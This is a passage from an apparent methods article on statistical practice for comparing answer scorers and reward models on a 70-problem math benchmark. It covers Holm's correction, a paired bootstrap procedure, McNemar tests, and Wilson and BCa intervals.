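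Testing many scorers has a similar effect. If twelve independent scorers assigned scores at random, the best would have an expected Acc@1 of about 60% on 70 balanced pools. On ExpertMath, 66 pairs of scorers and five metrics allow 330 comparisons.

Holm's procedure corrects for multiple comparisons by checking the smallest of m p-values against 0.05/m, the next against 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies such corrections to every pair of models, including pairs the user might not report. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes an overall test of whether any of several models differ. With two models, this test reduces to the paired t-test.

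### A procedure for comparing two scorers

1. Before looking at the results, name one metric, one pair of scorers, and the rules for ties and missing scores.
2. Compute the metric for both scorers on every problem, average over any variants, and subtract one scorer's result from the other's.
3. Draw 70 problems at random with replacement from the original 70, keeping each problem's difference intact, and record the mean difference.
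4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the recorded means form a bootstrap interval.
5. Report the interval and the number of problems behind each figure. For Acc@1, add the numbers of wins and losses and the exact McNemar test.
6. Treat every other metric and pair of scorers as exploratory, or correct for all of them.

For the example with 10 wins and 4 losses, the interval runs from about −2 to 19 points. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* resamples whole prompts in this way. Some studies also resample the items within each group, but Anglin (2026) found in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* that this makes intervals too wide when groups contain only a few items. With at most two variants per problem, it is better to resample only whole problems.

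Bootstrap intervals tend to be somewhat too narrow on small benchmarks, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in simulations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They found a similar problem with the usual normal approximation, whose 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. For a single accuracy, they recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. These methods differ most from the bootstrap near 0% and 100%. For example, the AceMath reward model's HumanWin is 0 out of 70, so every bootstrap sample also gives 0 and the bootstrap interval has no width, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 5.2%.

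The Wilson interval is for counts of successes, so it does not apply to an average AUC. The BCa bootstrap, which adjusts for bias and skewness, is a better option. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) found that BCa intervals contained the true value more often than simple percentile intervals at all nine sample sizes tested, both for micro-averaged AUC and for mean scores over images. An average of per-problem AUCs is closer to a mean score over images.
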